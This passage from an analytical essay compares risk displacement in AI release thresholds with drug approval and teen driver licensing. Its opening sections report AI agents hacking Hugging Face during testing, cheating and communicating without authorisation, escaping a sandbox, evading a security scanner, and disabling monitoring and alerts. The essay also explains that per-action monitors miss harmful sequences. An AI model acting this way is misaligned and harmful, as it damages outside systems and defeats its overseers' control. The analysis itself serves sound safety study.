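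Most of this information comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the training in May and June, when, by OpenAI's account, cheating and unauthorised communication were becoming more common.

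OpenAI quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1 and delayed its main training runs. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For models of Astra's class, the rule extends to all other work with tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. Less than a month after publishing that rule, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the agent in the September leak. Perhaps the alert about the leak was not one of the most severe, but the delay suggests that the new procedure was not yet working well.

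### Trouble in internal deployment and at other companies

The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that caused trouble when the company began to use it. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group had access to it, under monitoring.

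In one case, the model got out of its isolated environment and posted results on a public website, although it had been told to share them only on Slack. In another, it evaded a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem. The known harm was small. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, though competitors in a programming contest had already seen and used the model's idea.

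OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, and its controls mostly checked one action at a time, so a harmful sequence of innocent-looking steps could get through. OpenAI suspended internal deployment and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it rated everything they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access.

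OpenAI published this account on 20 July, several weeks after it had restored access. On the same day, it was discovering that agents in a different part of the company had broken into Hugging Face during tests. Those tests did not have the kind of monitor that gave one group of users better protection.

A more worrying report about internal deployment came in October, in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's attorney general says OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The article mentions no resulting damage. But OpenAI relied on monitoring more than any other safeguard after the summer, and an agent that can turn it off could do a lot of harm before anyone noticed.

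OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had visited the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. According to CBS News, the information they accessed there was publicly available. Free Press Journal mentions a more serious case, in which an OpenAI model accessed Australia's health system database. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was still reviewing how agents used the internet during training and evaluation, and admitted that it had been slower to disclose incidents than it would have liked.

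Other companies had similar problems during testing. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. ITPro has linked incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to "misconfigurations" at Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models. If that is right, a developer's risk during testing depends partly on how well its contractors set up the tests, and one contractor's mistake can affect several developers.

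### The pauses and California's lawsuit

After its two-week pause in August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the new caution to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It also acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

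OpenAI paused training in September, after the disclosures about government websites. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Free Press Journal says the pause applied to training on tasks that involve external tools, where most of the problems had occurred.

These pauses and the new monitoring both directly address risk inside the company. The pauses cut the time that models spent in a dangerous stage, and the monitoring should make each month there less dangerous. Withholding a release does neither unless the developer also changes what happens internally.

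On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing and by letting its agents enter other people's systems. He also alleges that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance whose potential harms outweigh its value to society. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, surrender any profits from it, and pay $2,500 for each violation proved at trial.

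The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They could range from a model opening a forbidden web page to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has been open about its investigation. No court has ruled on the allegations.

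CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta blaming the incidents on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he is right, OpenAI guarded its tests badly because it was in a hurry, which would have been a problem under either a strict or a lenient release threshold.

### Did release thresholds cause any of this?

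Like the Hugging Face breach, the other incidents show that a weakly guarded stage is dangerous, but they do not show that a strict release threshold made it dangerous. Boston 25 News repeats the Wall Street Journal's finding that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never scheduled for release. A release check cannot have delayed those models. OpenAI would have run the same cybersecurity test on Internal Model 1, with the same safeguards missing, even if its standard for releasing models to customers had been much less strict.

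A release threshold could still have contributed by creating a need for risky tests. OpenAI runs cybersecurity tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs for deployment, so some of the risky testing is done because of the release decision. A stricter threshold might require harder tests, and the difficulty of the tests contributed to the July incident. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents seldom gave up, and some turned to increasingly risky methods, especially when they had a lot of computing time to think. A company that wanted firmer evidence before release could therefore create more situations like this. But OpenAI's account contains no sign that the company made the test harder, or ran it more often, because it had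 tightened a release threshold.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra adds to the risk inside OpenAI only if it changes what happens there. If the company had released the model in October, its employees would presumably have used it then too. The delay might mean that staff spend longer with an early version that has weaker safeguards, that repairs require more training and testing, or that the company relies on the model more heavily for its own work because it cannot sell it.

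Suppose, as an illustration, that employees will use a model for 12 months whether or not the company releases it on time. The early version causes 1.5 units of harm a month inside the company, and the finished version causes 1 unit. If a stricter threshold delays the finished version by 3 months, employees use the early version in its place for those months, and internal harm rises by 3 × 0.5, or 1.5 units. Counting all three months as extra internal use would give an increase of 4.5 units and overstate the displacement ratio by a factor of three.

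To test whether a release threshold moves risk inside the company, a researcher would need to know when internal use of each model began and ended, before and after a company changed its threshold. The records should also show how much the company used each model, what the model could reach and which safeguards were running, because ten people using a chatbot create much less risk than thousands of agents with access to the company's code. If internal use per model rose after the change but stayed level at a similar company that had not changed its threshold, the threshold would be a likely cause. The researcher could then count incidents per thousand hours of use to see whether the extra use did harm. The researcher would still have to rule out the commercial motive that Stix and colleagues describe and allow for newer models being more capable.

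A smaller comparison is possible within OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month. It would be a first hint of displacement if employees used GPT-6.1 Astra more, or with fewer safeguards, in the months after it was withheld than they used GPT-6 Astra in the months after its release. Two models are too few to settle the question, but OpenAI should already have the data.

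The outside assessors who began work in November could produce the first independent estimates of how often things go wrong inside OpenAI. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will see some unreleased models, the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged and records of when someone intervened. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Unless the assessors also receive older records, they will have nothing from before the summer's changes to compare with their findings.

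### The case for holding a model back

Withholding a model may be well worth it even if doing so adds some risk inside the company. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Customers would have given the model their files, accounts and instructions on a scale that no company's staff could match. Even rare cases of the model exceeding its authority could have added up to a great many incidents, often where OpenAI could not see the damage. Inside the company, the same fault affects fewer people, and the developer can shut the model off for all of them at once.

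A delay also leaves time for repairs. OpenAI makes this case with its long-running model. A small group of employees found failures that the company's tests had missed, and customers would have found them instead if OpenAI had gone straight to a general release. The repairs also made the model safer for employees, so the time spent on them may have reduced the risk at both stages.

This argument is convincing where internal use is limited and closely watched, as it was for that model. It is much weaker under the conditions in which OpenAI tested Internal Model 1. The small number of users did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents reached the company over the internet without any employee asking them to. Theft is another exception, since withholding a model from release does not protect its weights.

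In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for withholding the model but objects that a private company should not be responsible for such a choice. The objection applies more strongly to a company's internal use of a withheld model. A cancelled launch is hard to hide from customers who are expecting a product, but a company can use the model on its own systems for months without any customer noticing.

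## Risk after approval, in medicine and in AI

A drug can pass an honest and competent safety check and still hurt people. Sometimes the check is partly to blame, for instance because the reviewers had to hurry. In other cases the danger was too rare for any affordable trial to find. Medicine has decades of records that help tell these cases apart, but AI has nothing comparable yet.

### How a drug reaches patients

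A new drug in the United States normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 tests it on a few dozen volunteers, mainly to learn what dose they can tolerate. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. The company sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to approve the drug. The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials, though *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes a shift over the past decade towards evidence gathered after approval.

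Drug trials often exclude people who are pregnant, very old or ill with something else, but once a drug is approved, doctors may prescribe it to all of them, sometimes for years. Most of the trials that support approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist.

The phases of clinical trials resemble the stages of AI development because more people are exposed as the evidence improves. But a drug company has no reason to give an unapproved drug to its own staff, so medicine has no real equivalent of internal deployment. Nearly all the harm is to trial volunteers before approval and to patients after it.

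### Which drugs go on to the next phase

A company whose drug must pass a test might be tempted to manipulate the results. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases*, looked for signs of this in the p-values for the main outcomes of phase 2 and phase 3 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if the drug did nothing, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. If companies were manipulating failed results to make them significant, there should be an unusually large number of p-values just below 5%.

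The researchers found no such pile overall. Phase 3 trials did produce significant results more often than phase 2 trials, partly because companies tend to give up on a drug after a poor phase 2 result, so the drugs that reach phase 3 are better on average. Adda and colleagues call this selective continuation. When they linked each drug's trials to account for it, selective continuation explained almost all of the difference among large companies. Among small companies, part of the difference remained, and the number of phase 3 results jumped at the 5% significance threshold. This could be because companies manipulated results in phase 3, where they had more at stake, or because they tended not to report failures.

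For the large companies, then, the gate between phases mostly stopped weak drugs before thousands of people took them. It also let through some drugs that were lucky in phase 2, and those will tend to do worse later. The same would happen if an AI developer trained several versions of a model and released the one that scored best on a safety evaluation. Part of that version's lead would be luck, so it would probably behave somewhat worse in use than its score suggested, even if nobody had cheated.

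### Approvals just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a drug. That year, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more staff. In return, the FDA must finish 90% of its reviews on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs and twelve months for the rest, and Congress later cut the twelve months to ten. The FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars if it missed its targets.

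Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported that drugs approved just before these deadlines were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. The FDA replied that their data contained mistakes. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that Carpenter accepted this, corrected the mistakes, added newer data and still found the effect. Of the 88 drugs approved on deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received a black-box warning (the most serious warning on a drug's label) or left the market, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the ratio fell from about 4.7 to 3. The new percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so classifying a few drugs differently could change the ratio considerably.

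In a larger, later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked whether the deadlines had changed when the FDA made its decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval in the sixth month was about eight times as high as in the fourth and twelve times as high as in the eighth. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For other drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month and moved to the tenth when Congress shortened the deadline. The deadlines seem to be the only plausible cause of this pattern.

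The researchers then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. The researchers adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience.

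Perhaps difficult drugs take longest to review, so they reach the deadline more often and would have caused trouble anyway. The adjustments only partly address this problem. Carpenter and colleagues address it better in a supplementary comparison, which matches the deadline approvals with drugs approved after a similar length of review in the years before deadlines existed. The result held up. They suggest that deadlines most harm the last steps of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and plans how to manage the drug's risks.

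This is good evidence that pressure at a gate can raise the risk after it, although the pressure came from a stricter timetable and the safety standard did not change. Congress wanted to reduce the harm to patients waiting for treatment, and some harm seems to have appeared after approval instead. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may do more good than harm, but they do not estimate a displacement ratio. A stricter safety standard could have a similar effect if reviewers had to check more in the same time.

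In AI, a planned launch date can act as a deadline. OpenAI dropped its October date for GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in tests, so that date was evidently not binding. A researcher could look for the FDA's pattern by checking whether a developer's safety approvals cluster just before announced launches, and whether models approved then cause more problems. Developers release too few models for a comparison as reliable as one based on 337 drugs, but evidence of clustering alone would be useful.

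### Harms that no trial could have found

Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new black-box warnings and the safety announcements that the FDA issues to doctors and the public. They found 123 such events, only three of them withdrawals, affecting 71 drugs (32%). The first event typically came about four years after approval, long after a six-month trial would have ended. A library blog post by katheride, in *Hot Topics*, reprints their abstract.

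The study also supports Carpenter's finding, though less dramatically. Drugs approved near their deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest, so a quick review is not necessarily careless. The FDA may finish quickly when the evidence is clear.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the deadlines could matter. Healio (2017) reports that 23.6% of the drugs were near-deadline approvals. If the other drugs have a rate of 1, the average for all drugs is

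0.764 × 1 + 0.236 × 1.9 ≈ 1.21

Without the deadline effect the average would be 1, so the deadlines would account for 0.21 ÷ 1.21, or about 18%, of the safety events. Even on the generous assumption that the deadlines caused the whole difference, at least four fifths of the safety events would have some other explanation.

Much of the rest is probably a matter of trial size. Suppose that a drug causes fatal liver failure in one patient in 10,000. The probability that a trial with n patients sees at least one case is

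1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If a drug kills 1 in 10,000 patients, a trial of 1,000 has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one such death. If the FDA required a trial twice as large, the chance would rise to only 18%. It takes about 30,000 patients to reach 95%, and even then doctors might not connect a single death with the drug. Yet if a million people take it after approval, it will kill about 100 of them. For rare diseases, a trial of 30,000 is impossible. Fewer than 150 Americans are living with Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that weakens the heart, and a trial that enrolled all of them would have at most a 1.5% chance of including a death caused by the drug.

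*Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that antibody drugs that had been on the market longer had more black box warnings, and that new warnings appeared at a rate of about 3.4% a year. The study suggests that wider use may reveal dangers that trials were too small to show, though it also raises the possibility that companies and regulators became better at making and reviewing such drugs over time.

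This harm would also have happened under the old standard, and a somewhat stricter one would prevent little of it, so none of it is displacement. Attributing it to strict approval would make the displacement ratio far too high. It does show that the stage after approval needs its own safety system.

AI developers have an advantage over drug developers here because they can run simulated tests cheaply and without endangering people. Running a model through 30,000 simulated conversations gives them a decent chance of finding a fault that occurs at random once in 10,000. But this works only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which a drug cannot do.

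### Accelerated approval and late trials

The strict standard also does harm before approval. During the HIV/AIDS crisis, people died while drugs that might have helped them were still in long trials. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. As *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains, a company may win approval with a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a shrinking tumour, if that sign is "reasonably likely" to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether they do.

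Accelerated approval lowers the threshold for release and leaves part of the testing until afterwards. The benefits can be large. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs gave 911,000 patients an extra 263,000 years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average. Anyone who wanted to abolish accelerated approval would have to count the loss of those months as harm that the stricter rule added elsewhere.

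In Downing's study, safety events after approval were 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval as for other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took some safety action on 36 of them, or 69%. That figure includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing did not count, so it is not directly comparable to Downing's 32%. Two of the 52 drugs left the market for safety reasons.

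A patient who takes a drug with accelerated approval may also have less protection than a patient in the confirmatory trial. A board monitors the trial's results and can stop it early, but no such board monitors patients who get the drug from their own doctors. After the FDA approved Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, several patients died of acute liver failure. By then, nearly 1,000 patients had received the therapy, and its confirmatory trial had missed its main goal.

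Confirmatory trials are often late. RAPS, a society for people who work in medical regulation, reports on a study that found that 54% of the 177 trials companies had to run for approvals between 2012 and 2021 missed their due date. In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials had trials behind schedule. Congress then changed the law so that the FDA could require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval and could withdraw a drug faster if the trial failed.

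In the most recent count, Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026. Seven were more than a year late, and the worst was almost five years late. The earlier count of 35 used a different method, so the drop may not be a result of the reform. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* looked at cancer drugs approved on the basis of trials without a control group. In the United States, 18 of the 67 that still needed confirmation had passed their deadline, compared with 4 of 78 in China. In defence of the system, Friends of Cancer Research's *30 years of accelerated approval* points out that 87 of 110 drugs awaiting confirmation had been approved within the previous five years, which means many of their trials were not yet due.

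Less useful drugs also tend to wait longer for confirmatory results. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, confirmatory trials that showed a high benefit took a median of 2.3 years, and the others took 3.9. Companies have less reason to hurry when a drug looks doubtful, because they can keep selling it until the question is settled. Ocaliva, a drug for a liver disease, received accelerated approval in 2016 and failed its confirmatory trials in 2024. The FDA then let it stay on sale while considering more data. Some patients had serious liver injuries, and the company withdrew the drug in 2025 at the FDA's request.

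Early approval can delay the confirmatory trial. Patients are less willing to risk getting a placebo once their doctor can prescribe the real drug, so enrolment usually falls when the drug goes on sale. The decision at one stage therefore weakens the check at the next. The new rule addresses this by getting patients enrolled before approval. In FDA data reported in Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*, cancer drugs took an average of 3 years to move to full approval if the trial was already running at early approval, and 4.9 years if it started later. Some of that gap may exist because well-organised companies start their trials early and would have finished sooner anyway.

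The rule burdens small companies. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which makes a drug for Barth syndrome, had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so it could not easily run the trial first. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and required the company to begin enrolment in early 2026, but a stricter reading of the rule might have kept the drug from patients altogether.

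### Uses that nobody approved

The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but doctors may prescribe it for others, a practice called off-label use. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label prescribing among office-based physicians*, used a 2001 national survey of American doctors to study 160 common drugs. They estimated that 21% of prescribing was off-label and that 73% of off-label prescribing had little or no scientific support.

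*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) reports that, among about 46,000 patients followed in Quebec, the rate of adverse events was 44% higher for off-label use than for approved use. Where strong evidence supported the off-label use, the rate was about the same as for approved use. The added risk therefore seems to come more from the lack of strong evidence than from the lack of approval.

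Off-label use could be a form of displacement. If approval for each new condition became more expensive, companies might seek fewer approvals and leave doctors to prescribe the drug off-label. But neither study compares prescribing before and after the FDA changed its standard, so they cannot show whether this happens.

A general-purpose AI model has no list of approved uses. Its developer tests it for a few severe dangers and some typical kinds of work, and customers then use it for whatever they like. In medicine, most of these uses would be considered off-label.

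### Limited release

Some developers now add a stage of restricted access between testing and general release. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI reserves the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra for vetted users. This lets defenders find and repair flaws before criminals get equally capable models. The same argument led to accelerated approval of drugs, since a model, like a drug, can't help the people who need it if they have no access to it.

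Developers also release models more widely while an important question is still open. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards may contain the danger, but they don't show whether it exists. Accelerated approval at least sets a date by which the company must answer the open question about its drug. A release rule for AI could likewise require developers to complete further tests by a deadline after release, with a consequence for missing it. The FDA's experience suggests that those tests should start before release.

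A developer can learn a lot about ordinary faults from a limited release, because a few busy customers may produce more sessions in a week than a drug trial has patients. It learns much less about misuse. A bank's security team will not try to trick the model into attacking a hospital, so months without trouble among such customers are weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could sign up. Drug trials have a similar weakness, since their volunteers are unlike later patients, but the gap matters more for misuse because criminals deliberately look for safeguards that nobody tested, whereas a drug's side effects occur without anyone trying to cause them.

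Limited release could also move some risk to trusted customers. If a strict threshold for general release leads a developer to build a less restricted version for them, that version can do more damage per user than the public one. Total damage may still be far lower because there are few users, but that depends on how carefully each customer controls its accounts and staff. One stolen password could give an attacker the version with the fewest safeguards. Measuring this shift in risk would require knowing how often outsiders gained access or customers broke the rules, and whether the developer would have offered the less restricted version under a looser public threshold.

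If something goes wrong, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can shut it off at once. The FDA took 30 months to remove Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after its manufacturer contested the decision. Under the new law, it removed the cancer drug Pepaxto in seven months. A developer that can react within a day can reasonably accept more uncertainty at release than a drug regulator can at approval, provided it notices the problem.

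### Open weights

This changes when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe open release as irreversible. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it can't take back weights that people have already copied. It also can't see what they do with the model, so it loses the means to detect abuse as well as to stop it.

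The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models. Z.AI has an interest in presenting open release as manageable, so the framework's list of problems is more convincing.

Some of these problems involve people who want to do harm. They can train the model further on examples that teach it to comply with dangerous requests. Tse and colleagues think that for the largest models this risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and skill. That is some protection, but once one group has retrained the model, everybody else can download the altered version and only has to run it.

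Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model to answer questions about insurance may make it less safe without noticing. This is closer to a pharmacist altering a drug's molecule than to a doctor prescribing the drug off-label, because the model itself has changed.

Repairs are the other weak point. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a flaw causes 1 unit of harm a month and that the developer fixes it after 3 months. If the developer hosts the model, the total harm is 3 units. If the weights are public, the fix helps only those who install it. When it covers 60% of use, the flaw still causes 0.4 units a month. That adds 8.4 units over the remaining 21 months of the model's two-year life, for a total of 11.4, even though the flaw and the original release check were the same in both cases. The gap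 is wider for deliberate misuse, since an attacker who benefits from a flaw will never install the fix.

Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter capability triggers for open models than for closed ones. This makes sense because a closed model has other safeguards after the release gate, including monitoring and withdrawal, while the safety of an open model depends almost entirely on the gate. The framework leaves out the risk of losing control of an AI because, they argue, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This seems too relaxed, because the ability to shut a model down would matter most if control were lost, and the weights of many capable models will be public by the time there is substantial evidence.

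Open release also has safety benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model for faults, check the developer's claims and try realistic attacks on it, and defenders can run it on their own systems. Medicine depends on this kind of independent work after approval, and closed models allow much less of it. Since a developer can publish the weights later, it could host the model first and learn from its use. But months of hosted use would not show what happens when outsiders retrain the model, so the developer would have to test retraining before publishing the weights.

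## When a stricter early stage leaves less experience for the next

A developer that hosts a model before publishing its weights can learn from a safer stage before entering a riskier one. Driver licensing works on the same principle, but in the United States the rules that protected the youngest drivers may have made slightly older drivers more dangerous.

### Graduated driver licensing

*Driving Among High School Students* (Shults, Olsen and Williams, 2015) reports that drivers of any age are most likely to crash in their first months of driving alone, and that the risk is highest for the youngest teenagers. Graduated driver licensing is meant to make those months safer for teenagers. A learner first drives only with an adult in the car. In the next stage, the teenager may drive alone but is barred from driving late at night, carrying several young passengers, or both. A full licence follows.

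The first American graduated driver licensing programme began in 1996, and every state had one by 2011, according to *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011). In most states the rules apply only to new drivers under 18, so a teenager who waits until 18 to get a licence can skip most of them.

Graduated licensing programmes seemed to work well for the ages they covered. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt and colleagues) found that drivers aged 15 to 17 had 30% fewer fatal crashes under laws rated good than under laws rated poor. But the study didn't include 18-year-olds, so it couldn't detect whether the laws moved some of the harm to that age.

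Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall included the older teenagers in a 2011 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011) reprints their abstract. They counted drivers involved in fatal crashes in every state and the District of Columbia in each quarter from 1986 to 2007. They compared quarters in which a state had a strong programme that restricted both night driving and passengers with quarters in which a state had none of the main elements.

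In *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems*, the dissertation behind the paper, Masten (2011) explains why the crash rates are per person of each age rather than per licensed driver. A programme can prevent crashes by keeping teenagers from driving, and a rate per licensed driver would miss that benefit. The dissertation also adjusts for unemployment, fuel use, other traffic laws, trends within each state and adult crash rates.

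| Age | Fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Change under a strong programme | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 28.2 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | 36.9 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
| 18 | 46.2 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | 44.0 | +5% | −2% to +13% |
| 16 to 19 | | −3% | −8% to +3% |

The confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Only the fall at age 16 and the rise at age 18 were statistically distinguishable from no effect. The dissertation found a similar pattern for weaker programmes, with 16% fewer fatal crashes at age 16 and 10% more at age 18.

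The 12% rise offsets much of the 26% fall because 18-year-olds have far more fatal crashes to begin with. Applying the percentages to the rates in the table gives about 10.7 fewer crashes per 100,000 people at 16 and 17 combined, and 7.7 more at 18 and 19. The displacement ratio (harm added elsewhere divided by harm prevented) is therefore about 0.7. This is rough because the rates are averages for all states and years. For strong and weak programmes together, MDedge quotes the researchers' own estimate of 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-olds and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds since 1996. The ratio for those two ages alone is about 0.8.

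Across all four ages, the best estimate is still a small benefit. Masten's dissertation estimated that three-stage programmes produced a net reduction of 470 drivers in fatal crashes over 12 years, and he concluded that the gains outweighed the losses. But the published interval runs from an 8% fall to a 3% rise, so the programmes may have saved many lives or, on balance, none.

### Why 18-year-olds might crash more

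Masten thinks the most likely explanation is that some teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the programme. More 18-year-old drivers are then beginners who have missed the supervised months the programme requires. After California adopted graduated licensing, fewer people got licences at 16 and 17, and more got them at 18 and 19. The state also doesn't require driver education for people who start at 18. Drinking is more common at that age, which could make a beginner's first months of driving alone even riskier.

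Another possibility is that teenagers who go through the programme reach 18 with too little practice at the things it restricted. Someone who has never driven friends home at midnight may now have to learn to do so at 18. Unlike Masten's explanation, this one applies to teenagers who followed the rules.

The rise was smaller at 19 than at 18, which Masten regards as a sign of delayed licensing. But the pattern also fits a lack of practice, because drivers who lacked it would catch up within a year or so.

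Masten's estimates for the separate parts of the programmes are a little more helpful. States that required learners to hold a permit for 9 to 12 months had 26% fewer fatal crashes at 16 and 17% fewer at 17, with no reliable change at 18. If less time driving alone were the main problem, those states should have had more crashes at 18. Requiring 50 to 60 hours of supervised practice was associated with 20% more fatal crashes at 18. Extra practice seems unlikely to make anyone a worse driver, but a demanding requirement could well persuade teenagers to wait until it no longer applied.

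Chance or some unmeasured difference between states could also have produced the rise. The interval at 18 only just excludes zero, and the researchers tested four ages. But they had reason to expect a rise at 18, because a journal editorial had warned years earlier that graduated licensing might cause one. Earlier studies of many states had been inconclusive. According to Masten, one found an 8% rise in driver deaths at 18, and McCartt and colleagues found a 3% rise under laws rated fair and a 4% fall under laws rated good, but none of these changes was statistically reliable.

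Masten also ran his analysis on drivers aged 40 to 59, whom teenage licensing rules should hardly affect. Even after his fullest adjustments, three of the 26 rules were associated with differences of 4% to 7% in these drivers' fatal crashes. One or two of those differences could easily be due to chance, but errors of that size would be large compared with a 12% rise.

A later paper, *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*, cites a study by Fell and colleagues that also found higher fatal-crash rates at 18 under strong programmes. But according to the paper, there is little reliable information on when young Americans typically get their licences and whether that has changed since graduated licensing began. This makes Masten's explanation hard to test.

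Walshe, Romer and colleagues studied 136,643 people for *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (2022). They found that applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to go through a graduated programme and driver training, did better in licence tests than those aged 18 to 24, who were exempt. This fits the idea that people who skip the programme start out less prepared. But people who choose to start late may differ in other ways, such as having had less access to a family car.

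The best evidence against a rise is Kaafarani and colleagues' study of a 2007 licensing law, described in *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth*. After the law, total crashes fell by 37% at ages 16 and 17, by 25% at 18 to 20, and by 15% at 25 to 29. If crashes at 18 to 20 would have fallen by 15% without the law, as they did among drivers in their late twenties, they ended up about 12% lower than expected (0.75 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.88). But the 18-to-20 group combines 18-year-olds with older drivers, and the figures cover all crashes, most of which are not fatal. Shults and colleagues also note that teenagers were driving less in those years, which could have reduced their crashes regardless of the law.

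A rise at 18 seems more likely than not, with delayed licensing as its main cause. What a state should do depends on the cause. If beginners are avoiding the programme, the state could extend it to new drivers over 18. That would do little for teenagers who completed the programme without enough practice. They need more driving in the conditions they will soon face alone.

### What a restriction prevents people from learning

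If lack of practice is part of the problem, each hour of driving that a restriction prevents has two effects. Suppose that the hour would have done *a* units of harm, on average, and would have taught the driver enough to prevent *L* units later. For that restriction,

D = L ÷ a

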